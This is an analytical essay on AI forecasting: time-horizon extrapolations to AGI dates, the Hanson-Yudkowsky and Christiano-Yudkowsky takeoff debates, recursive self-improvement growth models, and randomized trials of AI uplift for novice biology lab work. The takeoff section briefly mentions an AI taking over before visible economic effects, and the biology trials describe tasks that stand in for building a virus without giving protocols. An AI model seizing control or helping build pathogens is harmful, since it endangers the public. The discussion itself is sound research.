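The time-horizon trend gives a date for AGI only if one first decides how long a task AI must be able to do. If the horizon is now *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, the number of months until it reaches a length *H* is

$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h_0}\right)$$

The table starts from METR's lower bound of 16 hours in spring 2026 and uses the faster and slower doubling times from the previous section.

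| Task that AI must complete half the time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2027 | 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2028 | 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 2030 | 2033 |

Requiring a 99% success rate would add about two years at the faster rate and four at the slower one, if *β* is 1 for such long tasks. Even the strictest combination gives 2037. The slower trend gives 2050 only if AGI requires tasks that take a person nearly 20 billion working years. So people who forecast 2050 expect growth to slow down a lot, or they think the trend measures the wrong thing.

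The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to expect a slowdown. When the survey opened, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months, but not to reach 8 hours until 2030. That is little more than one further doubling in over three years. The median superforecaster expected 8 hours in 2028. Measurement could settle this disagreement within a year or two, if METR can find enough long tasks.

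There are reasons to expect AI progress to slow. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the good public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032. Alexander thinks AI might stall because it cannot learn continuously on the job, or because improvement is harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. But if AI speeds up AI research, progress could accelerate instead, and Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model.

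More data may not bring the two sides together, because they disagree about what the data mean. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters in 2025 because people drew such different conclusions from measurements of how well AI does AI research (METR, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration*, 2025). *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Those two groups have different information and incentives, but Sarma and colleagues say that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They write that "disagreement may persist until developments resolve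 the underlying empirical questions".

### Have the forecasts improved?

The most influential early model was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected when that much computing power would become affordable, with a median of about 2050. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than she assumed. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models with updated trends give central estimates of around 2030. Epoch AI's Direct Approach extrapolates from how models improve with more computing power, without the comparison to the brain. Its median was 2036 on the default inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct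 Approach model inputs*.

Measurement thus corrected the part of Cotra's model about how fast computing power would grow. The model also depends on how much computing power is enough to match humans. Estimates of the brain's computing power still vary by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in such assumptions can move the forecast date by decades.

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI, but researchers can check shorter-term forecasts, and experts have done badly on several. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent in 2026 on a benchmark of hard programming problems. The institute concluded from results already available that this forecast substantially underestimated progress. In May 2026, before the institute had closed its survey on time horizons,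 METR added a model with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes (Naam's figure for the same model was 4 hours), only slightly below the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.

In Murphy and colleagues' survey, the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. Few of the experts can have expected this within about a year, though an early result does not refute a 60 percent forecast.

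Some forecasters did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a group whose median date for human-level AI was 2030. The group's forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found the median forecast mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. This is some evidence in favour of people with short timelines, though predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting when AI will be able to do most jobs.

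The predictions in *AI 2027* have a mixed record. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one side pointed out that AI had sped up research by only 17 percent as much as the scenario predicted for that date. The other replied that the leading companies' revenue was now higher than predicted.

Another way to judge forecasters is by how they revise. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise immediately. AI Impacts' respondents have moved their dates earlier in every survey, which suggests that they were slow to adjust, though four surveys are not many. The AI Futures Project has revised in both directions, as good forecasters would, but so would people who are guessing. Sarma and colleagues cite an older study of 95 predictions, which found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever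 they were asked. The 2042 date fits that pattern, since it was 18 years away when AI Impacts collected it.

Sarma and colleagues also thought in April 2026 that the range of forecasts had narrowed. Two forecasts do not fit that well. The institute's survey, which closed in May, gave a median of 2050. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* in November that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year, though he added that "we also might not" see it.

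### Which decisions depend on the date

Many decisions don't depend on when AI will match humans across most work. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should hire technical experts, learn to test AI models and track trends whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Protection against dangerous capabilities should depend on what models can do now, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. Governments can base help for displaced workers on observed job losses, but they have to start setting up the insurance and retraining programmes before those losses appear, because that takes years.

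The date matters most for projects that take years to produce results. Suppose a funder is considering a research programme that would start now and finish in 2034. On Alexander's forecast, there is a 50 percent chance that AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs before the programme ends. On the median expert's figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, the chance that AGI exists even by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent. Some of that gap comes from differences in definitions. Still, a funder who accepts the first forecast has good reason to prefer one-year grants. Strict near-term safety rules also make more sense if AGI is close. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

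Sarma and colleagues say it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. This is true for a ministry hiring experts, but not for a funder choosing between a one-year project and a three-year one. The forecasts will probably still disagree when the funder has to commit the money.

In the meantime, research can offer a list of signs that it is time to reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and for AI that automates more than half of AI research. They are cautious about making policy respond automatically to such signs, because AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and none of these milestones alone led to a dramatic change in policy.

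## Will progress be gradual or sudden?

People who agree on when AI will match humans can still disagree about what the years around that date will look like. Some expect AI systems slightly weaker than humans to transform the economy first, so that the final steps continue changes already under way. Others expect the world to look fairly normal until one system becomes good at improving itself and leaves everyone else behind within months or even weeks. Researchers call this period the takeoff and describe it as slow or fast, or as soft or hard. They have argued about it for eighteen years. One bet on the question had a clear result but settled very little. The debate is now partly about research productivity, which economists can try to measure.

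### From Engelbart's mouse to a test for takeoff

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in late 2008. "Foom" was their word for an AI that rapidly improves its own abilities. Yudkowsky thought an AI would eventually become able to sustain its own improvement, with each gain helping it find the next until it neared the limits of its hardware. He saw plenty of room above the human level because neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and evolution put the brain together haphazardly. He also thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that architecture depended on a few deep insights.

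Hanson thought that powerful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computer tools to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the key insights decades early but never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson also distrusted Yudkowsky's growth mathematics. He argued that equations with only two factors that speed each other up can give infinite growth, but that real economies have dozens of interacting factors, which usually add up to steady exponential growth.

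Hanson and Yudkowsky did not even agree on what the claim was. Hanson took it to mean that one AI would grow by about twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that it might take some years to reach the critical point, and that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his argument.

It is hard to see what evidence could have settled this in 2008. Hanson took farming and industry as precedents, and Yudkowsky wanted to add the origins of life and the human mind, but learning more about these events would not show which of them AI will resemble. When Yudkowsky pointed to the visible flaws in human thinking, Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone to build a car. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report on the economics of self-improvement has a section titled "What We Want to Know versus What We Can Probably Figure Out".

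In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He reasoned that somebody would therefore build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first, and that this version would already transform the world. A slow takeoff in this sense brings large changes sooner than a fast one does.

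Paul Christiano's test, quoted in a comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, is whether world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now. The test is precise, but it measures the economy rather than AI. According to the same comment, AI could improve gradually without much economic effect. If businesses were slow to adopt it, a smooth rise in ability could count as a fast takeoff. Nobody can apply the test until the world economy is growing faster than it ever has.

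### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something that would resolve sooner, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in which the best high-school students in the world get nine hours to solve six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the forecasts and how Christiano would change his mind.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result in 2025 |
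|---|---|---|---|
| An AI built before one of the 2022–2025 contests could win gold | 8% | 16% | Yes |
| Such an AI could solve the hardest problem | 4% | No forecast | No |

Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. It would suggest to him that the pace of progress depends more on engineering effort than on the smooth scaling of machine learning, in which case an ability can appear soon after someone tries hard enough to produce it.

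Even these terms needed clarifying. Yudkowsky had first referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Traders on a prediction market about the bet argued over whether a model that did well on the previous year's problems would count. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano told them that by then he would judge only the 2025 contest.

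In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both models scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Contest officials graded Google's answers, and OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest.

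Christiano later confirmed the result, and the market resolved to yes. By his own rule, though, he would raise his estimate from 30 percent to something below 50 percent, because the AI had won gold without solving the hardest problem. He had been most confident about that part of the forecast. Yudkowsky had never given a probability that the AI would solve the hardest problem, so the result on that problem could not count for or against him.

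### Why a clean result settled so little

The two forecasts were close together. Suppose an observer in 2022 thought Christiano and Yudkowsky were equally likely to have the better model of AI. A gold medal, twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, would raise the observer's probability for Yudkowsky to 67 percent, while no gold would lower it to 48 percent. The observer would have put the chance of gold at 12 percent, and so would very probably have learned almost nothing. The expected information was about 0.01 bits, compared with 1 bit for a full answer.

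Even 67 percent was probably too high. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* objected that neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had spent much effort on the Olympiad question, and thought the shift in relative weight should be closer to 1.05 to 1 than 2 to 1. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

The Olympiad was also a weak test of their disagreement, as Christiano said in advance. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in the field, so a jump there would show little about areas where they invest a lot. Yudkowsky stressed that they had reached the question only after he named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world. He expected AI to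 take over before it had much visible effect on the economy.

Christiano offered a bet on growth, giving a 25 percent chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10 percent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. But if Yudkowsky was right, he could collect only when the end of the world looked close enough to rule out four such years, which Christiano called unsatisfying. They had also looked for outcomes that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, and found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days".

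The result could also support either side. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, written after the contest, argues that the time-horizon trend had implied it. OpenAI's o3 could handle 20-minute tasks at 80 percent reliability, and three doublings would bring that to 160 minutes, while contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. If this is right, the gold medal was one more point on a smooth curve, which fits Christiano's general picture even though he lost the bet. One commenter suspected, with some reason, that the argument was fitted after the fact, because it needs a faster than usual doubling time for mathematics and a guess about how far companies' internal models are ahead of public ones. Nobody could have made the argument in 2021, because METR had not yet published the trend.

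Even a better-chosen bet on the same contest would have shown little, because none of the problems happened to fall in the difficulty range where a leap would have looked different from a small step. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated 25 or below, and Google's earlier systems had already solved one rated 30 in a US contest and one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The unsolved problem was rated 50, a rating that only two earlier problems had received since 2000. Epoch AI thinks the real advance was in reliability, since the models had a single attempt at each proof and made no logical errors in five of them.

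Three companies, including the start-up Harmonic, solved the five easier problems at the Olympiad. In the 2008 argument, Hanson listed factors that would keep one competitor from pulling far ahead, including information leaking between rivals. The companies' matching results fit his expectation that rivals stay close together, although none of these systems was improving itself.

After the Olympiad, people mostly changed their timelines. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that the median forecast for the first AI gold medal had already moved from 2043 to 2029 between July 2021 and July 2022, and to 2026 by July 2024. It also notes that by mid-2025 many people put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 far above Christiano's 40 percent. One reader of the bet wrote after the contest that they had lost track of which models of the future had produced the disagreement.

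### When research feeds on itself

The dispute now centres on whether AI that does AI research would speed itself up. Economists write the growth of ideas in a form that makes Hanson's objection exact. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then the growth rate of *A* is

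$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\gamma}$$

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *γ* measures how much harder each improvement becomes as the easy ones run out. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}$$

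In words, *r* is how many times the quality of the software doubles each time the total research effort doubles.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A* to the power *λ* − *γ*, so it rises over time if *r* is greater than 1 and falls if *r* is less than 1. Hanson had said that the loop must be much stronger than the effects working against it. In this model, the loop outweighs those effects when *r* is greater than 1.

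How sudden the result would be depends on how far *r* is above 1. The table takes *λ* as 0.6 for illustration.

| Returns *r* | Each doubling of software quality takes | Speed of progress after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% longer than the one before | About a third of the starting speed |
| 1.2 | 7% less time than the one before | Twice the starting speed |
| 3.6 | 26% less time than the one before | Twenty times the starting speed |

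Replacing human researchers with a much larger number of AI systems could also cause a burst of progress, even if *r* is below 1 and the burst then fades.

Computing power complicates this, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Let *L* be research labour, human or AI, and *K* the computing power available for experiments. A standard way to combine them is

$$R = \left[a L^{\rho} + (1-a)K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

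The weight *a* measures the importance of labour, and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If *σ* is above 1, enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage limits research effort, however many researchers there are. With equal weights, *σ* at one half, and labour and computing power equal at the start, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the research effort. The loop then stops unless companies also get more chips.

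Estimates of both quantities allow either outcome. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If *r* is spread evenly over that range on a log scale, it has a 58 percent chance of exceeding 1. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

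*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of the model gave about 2.6, meaning that chips would hardly limit the loop. The other, which counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, gave about zero, meaning that the loop could not run at all on a fixed stock of chips. Both versions used the same data but made different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The companies know more about that than outsiders do.

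More years of the same data may not help much, because companies have increased their staff, chips and software quality all at once. This makes it hard to tell how much progress came from each.

### Measuring the speed-up

Researchers can measure directly how much AI speeds up the people who use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers were asked to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The researchers decided at random for each task whether the developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI.

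The slowdown is now out of date, since the developers used tools from early 2025. The gap between what they believed and what happened still matters, because much of the evidence on AI in research comes from people inside the companies reporting on their own work.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the trial had become hard to run. Developers who had also been in the first study took about 18 percent less time with AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less time, and the interval again included zero. Many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably left out the tasks on which AI helped most. METR considered the results weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and set out to change the design. As AI tools become more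 useful, fewer people will agree to work without them, so this kind of trial will become harder to run while its results become more important.

A large speed-up in coding can also produce only a modest one in research. If a researcher spends half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast, their research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. This may partly explain why Anthropic's index of how far AI has taken over the company's research and development showed no sustained twofold speed-up in September 2026. METR estimated that progress there had doubled in speed by October, but that estimate is rough enough to be consistent with the index.

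A doubling of speed could be a single gain from a useful tool, like the gain from better compilers, so it does not by itself show that acceleration is self-sustaining. Self-sustaining acceleration requires each gain to bring the next one sooner without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for this.

### Could the evidence come first?

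Someone who expects a sudden takeoff could accept that conclusion. While AI does only part of the research and people do the rest, only part of each gain returns as research effort. In the simplest version of the model, where AI does a share *f* of the work and the number of people stays fixed, progress speeds up only if

$$f > \frac{1}{r}$$

If *r* is 1.2, AI must do 83 percent of the research before progress feeds on itself. If *r* is 3.6, 28 percent is enough. So if AI does a quarter of the research and progress is not feeding on itself, this rules out only values of *r* above 4, which are already above Davidson and Houlden's range. Even a world heading for a moderately fast takeoff would show no self-sustaining acceleration for a long time, just like a world where it never happens.

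Better evidence could come earlier from experiments inside the companies. A company could give several teams the same computing power and different numbers of AI agents, then compare how much each team improves a model. The experiment would take some researchers' time and scarce chips, but it would measure, years before AI does most of the research, how well labour replaces chips. The results would apply to that year's methods, and *r* could later fall as software approaches its limits or rise if AI finds new kinds of improvement. The company also might not publish the results.

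Experiments of this kind could narrow the range, but firm proof would probably have to wait until AI did most of the research. The time left to act would then depend on the answer. Suppose AI has just taken over all the research and the first doubling of software quality takes three months. In the model with *λ* at 0.6 and *r* at 1.2, the doublings would continue for almost four years before software quality became infinite, though in practice some limit would stop them earlier. A government could watch the first few and still have time to act. If *r* is 3.6, the whole series would take less than a year, and the first two doublings would take more than five months.

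## Does AI help untrained people make biological weapons?

Researchers can test this question directly, which they cannot yet do with an AI takeoff. They can give AI to some untrained people and not to others, then compare how well the two groups do laboratory work that requires skills similar to those needed to make biological weapons. The largest such trial found no clear benefit from the AI models of mid-2025. But that result is weak evidence about the following year's models, and the leading AI companies had to decide on safeguards before the results were available.

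### Measuring uplift

Researchers call the extra ability people get from AI "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids this label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than they could without it. In most trials, the control group therefore gets the internet, and the other group gets the internet and AI. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that any differences in talent and background between the groups are due to chance. If 10 percent of the control group succeed and 15 percent of the AI group do, the uplift is 1.5 times, or five percentage points.

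Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute, such as a written plan, a set of questions on a computer, or safe laboratory work. Written plans are cheap to test, but they do not show whether the person who wrote one could carry it out.

### Written plans in 2024

In one of the first trials, the research organisation RAND asked small teams to play attackers and plan a biological attack over up to seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Expert judges scored the plans. According to the news site DailyAI, the teams with AI scored marginally lower and no team produced a workable plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates the published trials, lists 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64 for this one, so chance alone would often produce a difference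 at least that large. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4, and the experts got a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants worked alone and had five hours to complete five research tasks. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a ten-point scale. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect any but very large effects. OpenAI warned against judging a danger by statistical significance alone.

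Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both teams may have overstated their conclusions, since RAND tested only planning and OpenAI tested only information gathering. Such narrow tests could overestimate how much AI helps, because a good plan may fail in the laboratory, or underestimate it, because someone with a mediocre plan may do better with an AI to consult whenever something goes wrong.

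### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of actual laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety rules and, before being randomly assigned to groups, in how to use language models.

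The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main measure. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the control group (6.6 percent) completed all three. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was significant. Growing cells came closest to a significant difference, with 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the control group succeeding. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

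Other results favoured AI more. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task and an 85.5 percent chance that AI helped at least a little. The 95 percent interval for the uplift ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even hindered people. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

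Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI lowered their estimates of how much it had helped them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. If the panel had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded instead of four.

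The control group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, about two and a half times the control group's rate, to pass the usual test of significance. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, a trial with a control group success rate this low would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group.

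The trial also did not test everything an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because people may learn to use AI better than these novices did. For example, two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI.

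Even so, the trial changed some forecasts. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and superforecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged once the forecasters had seen the result and one another's answers. The forecasters also thought that human-caused outbreaks would be only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, presumably because they expect other obstacles to stop many people who have the laboratory skills.

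### An answer about last year's models

Righetti says four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the trial had taken four people more than a year of full-time work. At their recent rate of growth, AI's time horizons on software tasks would have doubled about twice between the start of the trial and its publication. Nobody has measured whether the help models give in a laboratory improves that fast.

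SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND reviewed the participants' chat logs and notebooks to find out why the AI group did no better. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a step in which participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original coding credited 56 of 60 people with the right choice, and since only 12 finished the task, the rest appeared to have failed in the lab work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. Many of the others had failed because of wrong choices, and the models had often given wrong advice. There is some evidence that the models' advice has improved.

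According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial still might not find a large uplift, because those 29 people may have been more able than the rest, and removing one obstacle leaves the others in place.

The uplift was already large on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes from the contrast with Hong and colleagues that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. If so, a computer-based trial could reveal a problem earlier than a laboratory trial, but it would overstate the uplift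 in physical work.

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026, but trials of written plans have continued. In one, the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to write a plan using either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, which was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that such a trial cannot measure hands-on skill, and that the company's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

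The comparison with Kimi K3, unlike one with the internet, measures what one more release adds to the models people can already use, which is what Reflection needed to know before releasing Beam. But if four releases in a row each multiplied success by 1.3, each increase would look modest, while together they would have multiplied it by about 2.9.

Righetti proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months and using it to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, so testing several models at once would add little to the total. He thinks the scarce resource is people who can run such trials.

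### Deciding before the answer

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 without waiting for the trial. In May, a month before it began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse, including classifiers that block a narrow class of dangerous answers. In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological capability as a precaution, which triggered additional safeguards. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model had reached the capability threshold for these safeguards.

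| Date | Evidence about uplift | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's own trial finds 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic adds precautionary safeguards |
| July 2025 | The laboratory trial is under way | OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent "High" as a precaution |
| February 2026 | The laboratory trial finds no significant uplift from mid-2025 models | The precautionary safeguards are already in use |
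| June 2026 | No published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models | Anthropic judges one threshold reached and the next not |

In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the next threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. At that time, the laboratory evidence on novices covered models a year older than Mythos 5.

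In May 2025 Anthropic applied a stronger safety standard to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" the need for it. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on the company's key tests. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Under such a rule, safeguards apply even when evidence is missing, so a later study can matter mainly by showing that they are unnecessary. Anthropic said it might remove them in that case.

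The rule fits the evidence companies can get in the days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Until recently, AI did worse than experts on biology tests, so companies could conclude that a model was not yet dangerous. Righetti writes that models now beat the experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer draw that conclusion from them, even if the true risk is low.

But "cannot rule out" could mean a 2 percent chance of danger or a 60 percent chance. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but lifting them should take a different amount of evidence in each case. To set that amount, a company would need to state a probability and say which results would change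 it.

Suppose that before a trial, a company thought there was a 40 percent chance that AI doubled novices' odds of success and a 60 percent chance that it had no effect. If the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling and found nothing significant, the company should lower its estimate to about 31 percent. If the company was worried about a tripling instead, its estimate should fall to about 16 percent. If the harm from missing safeguards is 20 times their cost, they are worth having at any probability above 5 percent, so neither result changes the decision. If the harm is only four times the cost, the threshold is 25 percent, and the trial changes the decision only in the tripling case. People who accept the same trial result can therefore disagree about safeguards because they disagree about how large the harm is relative to the cost.

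### The case against precaution

Safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic expects its classifiers to block some legitimate questions, and running them takes extra computing power. Critics of precaution can also point out that the best evidence contradicted what the alarming test scores suggested. The Greek site Enikos reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that today's chatbots had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk.

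The safeguards may also be aimed at the wrong people. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*, reports that experts see a more immediate risk in organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says in the article that AI amplifies existing expertise. If she is right, trials of novices could keep finding no effect while the risk from skilled groups grows. In a 2026 Anthropic test, PhD-level biologists using Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than those with only the internet, though the plans were not fully workable. Laboratory trials of experts would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define.

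Defenders of precaution answer that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, but it also partly supports the critics, since very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence.

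The stronger reply is that safeguards, as Righetti points out, take months to build, so a company that starts only after a trial has found a problem will be late. Starting early also gives companies time to reduce the number of legitimate questions they block. This argument works for models that run on the company's own servers, because the company can tighten or loosen the safeguards after release. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it has more reason to wait for good evidence before releasing them.

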